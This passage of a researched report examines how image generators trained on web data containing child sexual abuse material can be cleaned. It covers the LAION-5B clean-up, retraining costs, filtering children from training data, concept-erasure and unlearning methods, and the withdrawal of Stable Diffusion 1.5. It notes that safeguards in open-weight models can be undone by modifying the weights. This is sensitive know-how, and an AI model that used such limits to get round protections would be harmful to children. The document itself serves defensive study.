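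Known illegal pictures could also remain in the dataset. LAION compared only exact hashes and addresses, so it would miss a resized copy of a picture unless that copy was also on a list. The two hotlines' lists together account for at most 1,147 of the removed links. At least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the Stanford list, which Thiel's team had compiled with perceptual hashes and other methods that do not need an exact copy. Some of these may be lawful pictures that the team wrongly suspected, but a clean-up using only the hotlines' exact hashes would have missed them all.

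The Stanford team had suspected 3,226 entries, so at least 990 of them remained after the matching step. LAION doesn't explain why so many of the Stanford hashes matched nothing. Perhaps some websites had recompressed their pictures between LAION's download and Stanford's. The keyword filter may have removed some of these remaining entries afterwards.

LAION nonetheless describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the number of illegal links, and argues that estimates of many thousands are therefore wrong. The figure is an upper bound only for exact copies of listed files, many of which had probably gone offline. LAION also estimates that about 1,228 of the removed links were dead, because Stanford had validated only 1,008 as live. But the Stanford team examined only about half a percent of the dataset, so it may never have checked many of those 1,228 links.

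LAION's practical conclusion holds up better. It accepted that its filters alone could not guarantee protection, and recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from hotlines. It also strongly advised against using Re-LAION-5B in industry or to create end products.

Cleaning the dataset did not change any model already trained on LAION-5B. Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

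### What retraining removes

Retraining from scratch means starting again from random weights. Suppose that D is the original corpus, R the set of images that the developer removes and M the set of illegal images that the search missed. The new weights are

θ_new = train(D − R)

Retraining uses none of the images in R, so they can't affect the new model, however strongly they shaped the old one. The developer doesn't need to know what the old model learned from them. Researchers therefore judge every cheaper method against retraining. But D − R still contains M, and the new model learns from those images just as the old one did.

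Retraining "from scratch" also rarely means retraining the whole model. An image generator like Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs pictures, and the network that removes noise. Creţu and colleagues say developers usually train only the third part and reuse the other two, because training all three is expensive. Retraining the third part does not remove any influence that contaminated data had on the other two. This is a realistic concern because developers have used LAION's datasets to train openCLIP, a family of open models that others can use as text encoders.

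AI-generated training pictures create a similar problem. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained most of the experimental models in *No Safe Dose* entirely on pictures from the generators FLUX and Midjourney. A developer who does this may never download an abuse photograph, but the new model can still learn patterns from a generator whose training data nobody outside the company has checked. A thorough retraining therefore needs a record of where every component and every generated picture came from.

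### What retraining costs

Training an image generator has become much cheaper, but the price still depends heavily on how good the model has to be. *Z-Image* (2025), a report by the Alibaba team behind the image generator of the same name, states that the full training of this 6-billion-parameter model took 314,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H800s. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $628,000. The team says the model rivals leading commercial ones.

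In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 206 million parameters for $53, using a single consumer graphics card for 161 hours. They used only 625,000 pictures, some generated by FLUX and Midjourney. Their model scored 0.61 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the user asked for. An open model called i1, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.84 and cost about $380,000 to train.

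These sums cover computing time for training, but not salaries or the work of collecting the data. They also apply only if the developer still has the corpus and the training code, which someone who has only downloaded a published model does not.

For a large company, $628,000 is not much, but one retraining is not enough. Hotlines keep adding to their lists, so a corpus that passed a check in January may fail one in April. A company that retrained a model like Z-Image after each quarterly check would spend about $2.5 million a year on computing. Each new version would also have new weights, so people who had built adapters for the old one would probably have to remake them. Checking the corpus thoroughly before the first training run is much cheaper.

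### Removing a whole concept

Even if a developer removed every abuse image, the training data would still contain lawful pictures of children and lawful adult sexual content, which a model could combine to generate new abuse images. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

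Creţu and colleagues describe earlier attempts to filter training data by concept. Stability AI trained the Stable Diffusion 2 models without the pictures that LAION's classifier had rated as most explicit, but researchers later showed that the models could still generate sexually explicit pictures. In 2022, Alex Nichol and colleagues removed all pictures of people from the training data for a version of their GLIDE model, and they could not get that model to produce a person. This probably rules out CSAM as long as nobody modifies the model, but few users want an image generator that can't draw people.

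Removing only images of children, or only sexual content, is a compromise between these two attempts. In principle either should be enough, because the model then lacks one of the two things it would have to combine. Creţu and colleagues chose to test removing images of children, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted paintings, sculptures and pictures showing only part of a child's body, since a model could otherwise learn a child's shape from a statue and the look of skin from photographs of adults.

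### How many children the best detector misses

The researchers first tested how well more than 20 software detectors could detect children in pictures. Some estimated age from faces, one used the whole body, and others answered questions about a picture or looked for words about children in its caption. The main test set had about 10,000 captioned pictures of people from CC3M, a curated collection of web pictures. Human annotators had marked which of these pictures showed a child.

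| What the detector examined | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

For each group, the table shows the detector that found the most children. Adding the caption raised the share of children found by 6 percentage points but more than tripled the share of other pictures that the detector wrongly flagged. The best result on a second test set, drawn from LAION's data, was 92.4%.

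A miss rate of 6.1% leaves a great many pictures in a corpus the size of the ones developers use. Take 2 billion pictures, about the size of LAION-5B's English part, and suppose that 7% show children, as in CC3M:

- Pictures showing children: 2 billion × 0.07 = 140 million
- Pictures of children that the detector misses: 140 million × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million

The filter would also discard many unrelated pictures. When Creţu and colleagues applied it to CC3M, it removed 27.2% of the pictures, although only about 7% showed children. If the proportions were the same, it would delete about 540 million of the 2 billion pictures, and roughly three quarters of those would not show a child.

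Checking the pictures is also slow. At 0.17 seconds each, one processor would need more than ten years to check 2 billion pictures. That is nearly 100,000 processor-hours, about a third of what Alibaba used to train Z-Image. The most accurate detector for the LAION pictures took 7.5 seconds per picture because it relied on commercial online services, so the researchers used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the children.

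### Models trained with and without the filter

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators on two collections, 2.3 million pictures from CC3M and 34.3 million pictures containing human faces from LAION-Face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those that remained after filtering. Both models started from the same weights and were trained on the pictures in the same order, so that the filtering was as nearly as possible the only difference between them.

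The proxy concept was a child wearing glasses. Such pictures are harmless, and glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take them for a child. Human raters used a seven-point scale to record how confident they were that each of the models' outputs showed a child with glasses.

Filtering clearly lowered the ratings, by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. The average apparent age of the children who did appear rose from about 7.5 to about 15, and it was still at least six years higher when the researchers used software to find more effective requests.

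But the filtered models could still produce the proxy. If a share r of a model's outputs show the unwanted concept, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues calculated that this chance would reach 95% after 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the LAION-Face model. This implies that r was still above 20% for both. For someone to need 1,000 attempts, r would have to be about 0.3%.

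The filter made depictions of young children much less common, and this age shift is a real gain. But it does not make the output lawful, because a sexual picture of a fifteen-year-old is also CSAM. The people depicted are also closer to 18, where age is hardest to judge.

These results apply to people who use a model as its developer released it. Modifying open weights removed the protection, and further tests suggested that this would happen even if the filter were perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

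The proxy may make filtering look weaker than it would be against CSAM. The children the detector missed presumably included some who wore glasses, so the filtered models may have learned the combination from direct examples. A developer who had also removed known CSAM would have left fewer direct examples. On the other hand, the models were small, and a larger one might combine concepts more easily. The study also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that keeps its weights private would normally screen requests and outputs too.

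### Mothers, women and playgrounds

Children appear in many pictures that people would describe by some other word, so removing images of children from the training data also changes how the model depicts other subjects. The researchers prompted each model for a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each.

The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble generating pictures of playgrounds. Every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter had probably removed most of those pictures. The CC3M model did not have this problem because more than half of the pictures in that collection show no people, and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

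Both filtered models produced mothers who looked older. The one trained on LAION-Face also drew women and mothers more often in the style of a painting or other artwork. The researchers had the impression that more of the mothers wore head coverings, but they did not measure this. The filtered models were, if anything, better at producing a recognisable mother, perhaps because fewer of their training pictures also had children in them.

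Repeating the training with filters that wrongly flagged fewer pictures did not solve this. Two of the problems on LAION-Face went away, but the CC3M model now had trouble with playgrounds and drew mothers as artworks more often. The standard measure of overall picture quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed nearly all of these effects.

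### Whether the number or the share of missed images matters

Kale and colleagues list partial cleaning as an open problem, and ask whether removing, say, 99.9% of the unwanted pictures would be enough. In the example of 2 billion pictures, that would leave 140,000 pictures of children. This is 14 times the number left in the filtered CC3M data, where the model could still produce the proxy. As a share of the corpus, however, it is about 80 times smaller. Whether removing 99.9% is enough may therefore depend on whether the number of remaining pictures or their share of the corpus matters.

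Creţu and colleagues think larger datasets make filtering less effective, because more pictures of children remain and the models generalise better. They point out that the model trained on filtered LAION-Face needed fewer attempts than the one trained on filtered CC3M. But by their figures, children made up about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face data and only 0.6% of the filtered CC3M data, so the higher share of children could equally explain the difference.

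The best evidence on this question comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on corpora with different shares of unsafe pictures, which included nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and several other subjects. They did not use or test for CSAM. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary requests and 9,000 designed to elicit unsafe pictures, and used a classifier to assess the results.

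| Unsafe share of about 8 million training pictures | Unsafe outputs, ordinary requests | Unsafe outputs, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

To separate the effect of the number of unsafe pictures from that of their share, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a corpus of 8 million and into one of 1 million. Across all requests, 20.6% of the first model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% of the second's. When the researchers instead kept the share at 1.2% and cut the corpus from 8 million to 1 million, the rate barely changed. At a fixed amount of training, then, the rate depended on the share of unsafe pictures rather than their number. This is good news for developers with very large corpora if it also holds for billions of pictures and for a single narrow concept, neither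 of which the study tested.

The top row of the table is less encouraging. Nearly a fifth of the adversarial requests still succeeded when the training data contained no pictures that the classifier had labelled unsafe. Unsafe pictures that the classifier missed can explain only a small part of this, because retraining the model only on pictures that four different classifiers had all passed lowered the overall rate from 16.6% to 13.6%. The researchers attribute most of the remainder to the model's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones.

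These results can't be applied to the removal of known CSAM alone, because the smallest non-zero share that Friedrich and colleagues tested was 0.6%, about 35,000 times the rate of validated abuse images in LAION-5B. If the effect shrinks in proportion, removing those images would make no measurable difference to a model's general abilities, and the case for removing them would rest on the harm to the victims. Lawful sexual images made up about 3% of LAION-5B, which is within the tested range. Nudity and sexual content were also the categories in which outputs followed the training data most closely.

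If a developer can remove only sexual content or only pictures of children, this favours removing the sexual content. It is probably a smaller part of a general web corpus, and removing it does not affect concepts such as mothers and playgrounds. Stable Diffusion 2 shows that the filter will miss some sexual content. The comparison is tentative because nobody has yet tested removing sexual content with a proxy and human raters, as Creţu and colleagues did for removing pictures of children.

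Later training can also undo part of the benefit. Developers usually finish a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of attractive pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, the unsafe rate of their cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Developers should therefore test a filtered model after fine-tuning it.

### Quality, and an alternative to deletion

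Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of picture quality from filtering, but they removed only 1.2% of the data. The downside becomes visible when a filter removes much more. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) marked 11 categories as restricted in CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web pictures. The categories, which included weapons, copyrighted characters, children and five harmless subjects added as a test, together covered 38% of the collection.

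A model trained without the discarded pictures produced a restricted subject in 0.11% of requests for one, compared with 29% for a model trained on everything. But its score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow detailed descriptions, fell from 84.2 to 79.3, even though the researchers had removed all requests for restricted subjects from the test. The model trained on everything had also learned about lighting, composition and how objects fit together from the discarded pictures.

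An alternative is to train on everything but store the restricted knowledge in a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Software splits each caption into a part that names the restricted subject and a part that describes the rest of the scene, and each part has its own set of weights. After the deletion, the model scored 82.3 on DPG-Bench and produced restricted subjects in 1.6% of cases.

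This recovers more than half of the lost quality, but the model still produces a restricted subject about 15 times as often as a model trained without the pictures. That may be acceptable for copyrighted characters, but it is harder to accept when a single output can be a crime. Developers also can't use the method on CSAM itself, because they would have to train on it. At most, they could use it to isolate a model's knowledge of a lawful ingredient, such as adult nudity. The researchers tested the method against adversarial requests, which is a milder test than letting people modify the weights.

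The separation works best when the developer plans it before training. Sundara Rajan and colleagues tried to add it to a finished model, and the result was worse even though they retrained on all the original data. They also compared their method with several that edit a finished model's weights directly, which takes far less computation than retraining. The best of these still produced the unwanted subjects 7% of the time and noticeably reduced the quality of pictures of permitted subjects.

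## Can unlearning remove the contamination from trained weights?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it has learned, ideally with much less computation than retraining it in full. Researchers use the word for two goals, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) calls removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training images on the weights. Suppression makes a model less likely to depict a concept, regardless of which images it learned the concept from.

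A developer who finds 1,000 abuse images in a corpus after training might want both to remove their influence from the model and to suppress its ability to generate such images. Removal matters most to the people in those images, and suppression to children whom someone might depict in new ones. At present, removal requires repeating nearly all of the training, while suppression takes little compute but is incomplete.

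### What exact unlearning requires

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removal. If D is again the original corpus and R the images to delete, unlearning is exact when

distribution of unlearn(train(D), R) = distribution of train(D − R)

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures, and parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, so the same corpus gives a different weights file every time. Exact unlearning therefore has to make every possible file exactly as likely as it would have been if the developer had trained without R.

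Subtracting an image's effect from the finished weights is not feasible, because each training update starts from the weights produced by all the earlier updates. An abuse image used on the first day of training slightly changes what the model learns from every later image, and nobody has an efficient way to trace that effect through millions of updates.

Differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one picture can affect the weights, does not meet the standard either. The limit is small but always above zero, because a model that no picture could affect would learn nothing.

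### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make exact unlearning cheaper, provided that the developer plans for it before training:

1. Split the corpus at random into S parts, called shards, with each picture in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging any information between the models.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
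4. To delete a picture, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

With 100 shards, deleting one picture means retraining one model on about 1% of the data. The removal is exact because the other 99 models never used the picture.

The saving disappears when the unwanted pictures are numerous and scattered. If K illegal images are spread at random over S shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of untouched shards is

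S × (1 − 1/S)^K

For 1,000 images and 100 shards, this is 100 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.004, so the chance that at least one shard needs no retraining is roughly 1 in 230.

| Illegal images in the corpus | Expected number of shards to retrain, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 300 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of deletions is less than about three times the number of shards. The Stanford audit of LAION-5B alone validated 1,008 entries.

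The method also divides each shard into slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the deleted image was used. This helps little when there are many images to delete. If 1,000 are spread over 100 shards, each shard contains about ten, and the earliest of the ten lies on average only about a tenth of the way through, so retraining usually has to restart near the beginning of the shard.

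A developer could use more shards, but limiting retraining to 10% of the data after 1,000 deletions would take about 9,500 of them. In a corpus of 2 billion pictures, each shard would then contain about 210,000, and models trained on so little data are much weaker. Bourtoule and colleagues tried 20 shards on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. After 39 deletions, their method was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of test pictures for which the right label was among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data reduced such losses to about 2 points, but this does not help if the public data are the source of the contamination.

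Bourtoule and colleagues describe a variant for developers who can predict which data they will have to delete. It groups those data together instead of spreading them across shards at random. Most of the CSAM that Thiel's team found in LAION-5B was among the 3% of entries tagged as explicit, so a developer could have put all of those entries into three shards out of 100. But a developer who can identify the riskiest images before training would do better to check them or leave them out.

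Sharding is also poorly suited to image generators. The models in these experiments sorted data into categories, so they could vote on a label, whereas a generator produces a whole picture. A developer could average the noise estimates of 100 separate networks, but would then have to run all 100 at every step of making each picture. Cooper and colleagues also point out that sharding cannot be added to a model after training, which rules it out for every image generator already in circulation that was trained in the usual way.

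Approximate unlearning relaxes the standard. Some methods adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that the result is similar, by some mathematical measure, to a retrained model. The proofs depend on assumptions that real training may not satisfy, and Cooper and colleagues note that researchers have developed nearly all of these methods for classifiers. Most unlearning research on image generators has focused on concept erasure, which does not try to remove particular images.

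### Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Concept erasure starts from a description of what the model should stop depicting. The best-known method comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, and it needs no pictures, only the concept's name. Suppose the concept is "golf ball":

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other will change.
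2. The changing copy starts to generate a picture of a golf ball and stops partway, while the picture is still noisy.
3. The frozen copy estimates the noise in this picture twice, once with the words "golf ball" and once with no words. The difference between the two estimates is what the words contribute.
4. The software subtracts this contribution from the estimate made without words. The result is a target that points away from golf balls.
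5. The software adjusts the changing copy so that its own estimate, given the words "golf ball", moves closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. In symbols, training makes the following as small as possible:

‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − [ε_θ\*(x_t, t) − η(ε_θ\*(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ\*(x_t, t))]‖²

The symbol θ stands for the weights that change and θ\* for the frozen original weights, x_t is the unfinished picture at noise level t, and c is the concept's name. The network's noise estimate is ε, and where c is missing, the network makes this estimate without any words. The number η sets the strength of the erasure. If the frozen model's estimate for one point in the picture is 0.2 without words and 0.5 with them, the words contribute 0.3. The target is −0.1 when η is 1 and −0.7 when η is 3.

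The method uses no training images, which is an advantage when a developer cannot legally possess the material, but step 2 has the model begin generating the concept. To erase CSAM, the developer would have to prompt the model for it, and Kale and colleagues describe such prompting as illegal in the United States. In practice, a developer would therefore erase a lawful ingredient, such as nudity.

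Gandikota and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 requests from I2P, a public set of requests that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the edited one 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained from scratch on filtered data, produced 417. Increasing η removed more nudity but also did more damage to the model's pictures of ordinary objects:

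| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removed about half of the remaining nudity and did about five times as much damage.

Some concepts were harder to erase than others. A classifier recognised a golf ball in 97% of the original model's attempts to generate one and in 6% of the edited model's. For churches, the rate fell only from 74% to 54%. The edited model left out features such as crosses but still generated the buildings.

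Erased concepts have proved recoverable, although Gandikota and colleagues had earlier written that erasure made a model "safe to distribute" even to people with access to its weights.

### Editing the weights with a formula

Other methods calculate the new weights in one step. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and others published in 2024, works on the layers through which the words of a request influence the picture. In each of these layers, a matrix of weights W₀ multiplies the text's embedding. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, build on the same idea. Without their additions, the calculation looks for the new matrix W that minimises

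Σ_i ‖W c_i − v‖² + Σ_r ‖W c_r − W₀ c_r‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The c_i are the embeddings of the concepts to erase, and v is the layer's response to an empty request. The first term therefore pushes the model to treat "golf ball" as if the user had written nothing. The c_r are embeddings of ordinary text, and the second term keeps the model's response to them as it was. The third term discourages large changes overall, and λ sets how strongly. Unlike the training of a neural network, this problem has an exact solution:

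W = (Σ_i v c_iᵀ + Σ_r W₀ c_r c_rᵀ + λW₀)(Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_r c_r c_rᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and I is the identity matrix. A computer can work this out without any training pictures, and without generating one.

The formula also explains two weaknesses of the edit. Embeddings of different texts overlap, so changing the response to one text changes the response to similar texts unless the second term protects them. The edit also leaves most of the model unchanged. Deng and colleagues report that methods of this kind change 2.23% of the weights in the main network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in its larger successor, SDXL. The edit weakens the connection between the words and the picture, but the rest of the network can still represent what the concept looks like.

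### How well erasure works on lawful concepts

The published results on unlearning concern dogs, logos, painters, celebrities and adult nudity. Until recently they were hard to compare, because each team chose its own data, measures and settings. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve methods in the same way, using nine measures. Some measure how often the concept still appears in response to ordinary and adversarial requests. Others measure picture quality and whether the model can still produce everything else. The comparison used adult nudity as the concept and found significant trade-offs between erasing it and preserving picture quality.

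A single measure is not enough to judge unlearning. When Deng and colleagues used UCE to erase ten kinds of object from SDXL at once, a classifier found none of the ten in the edited model's output, but the model had collapsed. Its score for matching pictures to requests fell from 31.6 to 22.3, and the standard measure of picture quality, for which lower is better, rose from 11.9 to 37.4.

For nudity, they used the I2P requests again and counted exposed body parts with a detector. They also audited each model's internal representations to see how much of the concept remained, regardless of what appeared in its output.

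| Model or method | Body parts detected | Audit score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 694 | – |
| Fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues | 317 | 0.13 |
| UCE | 354 | 0.15 |
| AdvUnlearn, the best earlier method by detections | 236 | 0.11 |
| New method of Deng and colleagues | 77 | 0.79 |

AdvUnlearn had the fewest detections of the eight earlier methods, so a developer who looked only at outputs would have thought it the most thorough. But it also had the lowest audit score, though a companion audit score put it ahead of the other two earlier methods in the table.

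The new method also changes layers that receive no text, and on these figures it is a large improvement, with 89% fewer detections than the unedited model. Its audit score deserves some caution because Deng and colleagues used signals from the same kind of audit to guide the erasure. They acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing procedure. The method also left 77 detections, and incomplete removal matters more for an illegal concept than for nudity.

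The detector, NudeNet, also has a contamination problem of its own, because it comes from the same project as the dataset in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images. Gandikota and colleagues used NudeNet too, so research on cleaning up image generators relies partly on it.

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods much more broadly, using 206 concepts and 13 measures. They conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. Most methods also harmed concepts that look similar to the erased one more than randomly chosen ones, and they shifted the people in the pictures towards men and white people, to varying degrees. Overall picture quality mostly held up, so measuring it alone would not have revealed these side effects. Erasing a concept takes between 30 seconds and 50 minutes, which is quick compared with retraining.

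Combined concepts are particularly difficult to erase. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "car" did not erase "red car", and that erasing "red car" damaged the model's pictures of red buses. CSAM is also a combination of concepts. Trying to erase only the combination could damage the model's ordinary pictures of children, and erasing all nudity would also remove lawful art and medical illustration.

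### The argument against relying on unlearning

Cooper and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue that these problems are not only due to the methods being new. They say people also expect unlearning to do things it cannot do even in principle, because removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs cannot substitute for each other.

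Suppressing a model's outputs leaves the influence of the training data in place, so it probably does not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove certain data. Removing the data, however, does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar pictures. Cooper and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey because it learned from people's own photographs of places such as Disney World.

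This creates a problem for retraining, which Cooper and colleagues call the "gold standard" only in quotation marks. The developer must first decide which data to delete, but a concept has no clear boundary. If too little is deleted, the model keeps the ability, but deleting every picture from which it could piece the concept together may destroy much of its usefulness. The ability to generalise makes a generator valuable but also lets it produce things that weren't in its training data, so Cooper and colleagues advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

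They think CSAM is one of the few cases where removal may be necessary, though still not sufficient. Kale and colleagues go further and say that CSAM requires exact unlearning, with strict guarantees that the images have no effect on the model's output. This is the right standard for the victims in the images, but a model that met it could still produce CSAM by combining concepts it learned from other images.

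### What suppression can still do in a hosted service

The argument for suppression is that it can be useful without being perfect, which Cooper and colleagues themselves accept. They recommend treating unlearning as a problem for the whole system, with the edited model as one safeguard among several, and suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than demand perfect results.

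A hosted service can combine erasure with a filter on the model's output, and the two reductions multiply. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses to some kind of request are unacceptable, and that erasure cuts this to 0.1%. If a filter then catches 95% of the remaining unacceptable pictures, one response in 20,000 gets through. The real figure would probably be worse, because the pictures that survive erasure may also be the ones the filter is most likely to miss. But even a much weaker combination would be clearly better than either safeguard alone.

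The operator can also limit how often someone tries. If 1% of attempts produce an unacceptable picture, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one before filtering. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, and reaching 63% takes 1,000 attempts. An operator that watches for abuse can close the account long before then.

A publisher of open weights can't rely on erasure to stop someone who sets out to produce CSAM, because nobody limits that person's attempts and the publisher cannot make anyone run a filter. Erasure can still help people who use the model as published and do not want illegal pictures. Göller and Steinebach found a real risk that such users will get them anyway.

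A service that suppresses a concept must also retain some information about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a filter can recognise only what its makers have trained it to. A company might therefore remove every abuse image from its generator and still depend on a classifier trained on such images.

### Why a developer can hardly verify removal

A company that says it has removed the influence of 1,000 abuse images from its model cannot prove it with the weights alone. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data can have different weights, and that models trained on different data can have the same weights. A finished model is also only one draw from a distribution of possible models, so to compare distributions, an auditor would have to train many models with the images and many without them.

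Exact unlearning therefore has to be proved from the training procedure. A company that has retrained its model can keep the hash of every file it used, together with the code and the training logs. A hotline can then compare those hashes with its own list, and neither side has to send the other a picture. This check is workable, but it covers only known material and depends on the company's records being honest and complete. An auditor can't repeat the training and compare the weights files, because randomness in training would make them differ anyway.

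Concept erasure leaves no such record, because the model did train on the abuse images and the later edit does not change that. Any evidence has to come from the edited model's behaviour, and each of the obvious tests requires something that the developer may not have or do:

- To see whether the model still reproduces an abuse photograph, someone has to compare its output with the photograph.
- Membership inference, a family of tests that estimate whether a particular picture was in the training data, requires that picture.
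- To measure how often the model still depicts the illegal concept, someone has to try to generate it.

These tests are routine for objects such as golf balls. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each class of object and used a classifier to count how many showed that object. A developer can't do this for CSAM. Deleting the images from the corpus also removes the material needed for the first two tests, except for any restricted copy that the company must preserve after reporting them. Only the police may both hold the photographs and generate new images.

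Developers therefore test unlearning on proxy concepts such as adult nudity. A large drop in nudity during these tests is good evidence that the model produces less of it, but does not show whether the model has kept the face of a particular victim, which could appear in a picture without nudity. Inspecting the weights may reveal that someone has specialised a model for harmful use, but a thousand images among billions would leave a much fainter trace.

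People who have only downloaded a contaminated model can do the least about it, because they have neither the corpus nor the training records. They can suppress a concept, but they cannot remove the images' influence or show that anyone else has. Kale and colleagues add that whoever discovers the contamination may struggle to get the original developer to retrain.

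## What does withdrawing released weights achieve?

A developer who can neither retrain nor repair a contaminated model can still stop distributing it. The best-documented example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its publisher withdrew 22 months after release. By then people had downloaded it millions of times, and a copy soon appeared on the same website.

### How Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn

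Several organisations had helped make the model, so it was not obvious who should withdraw it. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), Runway released it in October 2022, building on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI provided the computing power but later stressed that it had neither released nor maintained this version. Hugging Face hosted the file.

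In December 2023, Thiel's Stanford report called for an end to models built on version 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards, according to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering the model for download. But Lloyd Richardson, technology director at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, said of the release, "We can't take that back", because many people already had the model on their own computers.

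Eight months later it was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). David Evan Harris and David Willner, the AI safety specialists who wrote the essay, had been asking the companies why the model was still available. It disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, but Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model. Runway said the next day that it had removed the model itself, and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained, ABC News reported.

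The statement quoted in the press did not mention abuse images. Harris and Willner thought their questions had prompted the removal. The timing fits, since Harris had contacted Runway only days earlier, but Runway gave a different reason.

A copy was back within nine days. Hugging Face lists the same model under another account, last updated on 7 September 2024. In November 2025 the site showed 2.36 million recent downloads of that copy.

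Thorn found no sign that other platforms had removed the model either. One told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would act only on evidence of misuse. Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had published such evidence in June 2023.

Platforms can choose to remove copies that other users have uploaded. After LAION withdrew LAION-5B, Thorn found what appeared to be a copy of the dataset under another user's account on Hugging Face. Thorn reported it, and Hugging Face disabled access.

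### What withdrawal can do

Withdrawal ends official distribution, so the publisher stops supplying a model it made partly from photographs of abuse. Thorn argues that a model trained on CSAM always has different weights from one trained on the cleaned data, so the abuse images helped shape even its harmless pictures, though the difference may be far too small to see.

Publishers may also have a legal reason to withdraw weights. Lawyers disagree about whether a model that has memorised training pictures counts as a copy of them. If a court decided that it did, publishing a model that had memorised an abuse photograph could be illegal. It would be hard to show that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has memorised one, because researchers have rarely extracted training pictures from models of that family.

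Second, withdrawal makes the model less convenient to obtain. Old links and installation guides stop working, and programs that download the model from its official address fail until someone updates them. The download figures suggest that this effect was modest or short-lived. The copy's 2.36 million downloads were about 60% below the original's 6 million, but they came 15 months later, when better models were available, so withdrawal may explain little of the fall. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people obtained the model, because software often downloads the same file repeatedly.

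Withdrawing a model's weights makes them harder to get, which mostly affects people who do not yet have them. That group includes some future offenders, but the withdrawal would not affect an offender who saved the file in 2023.

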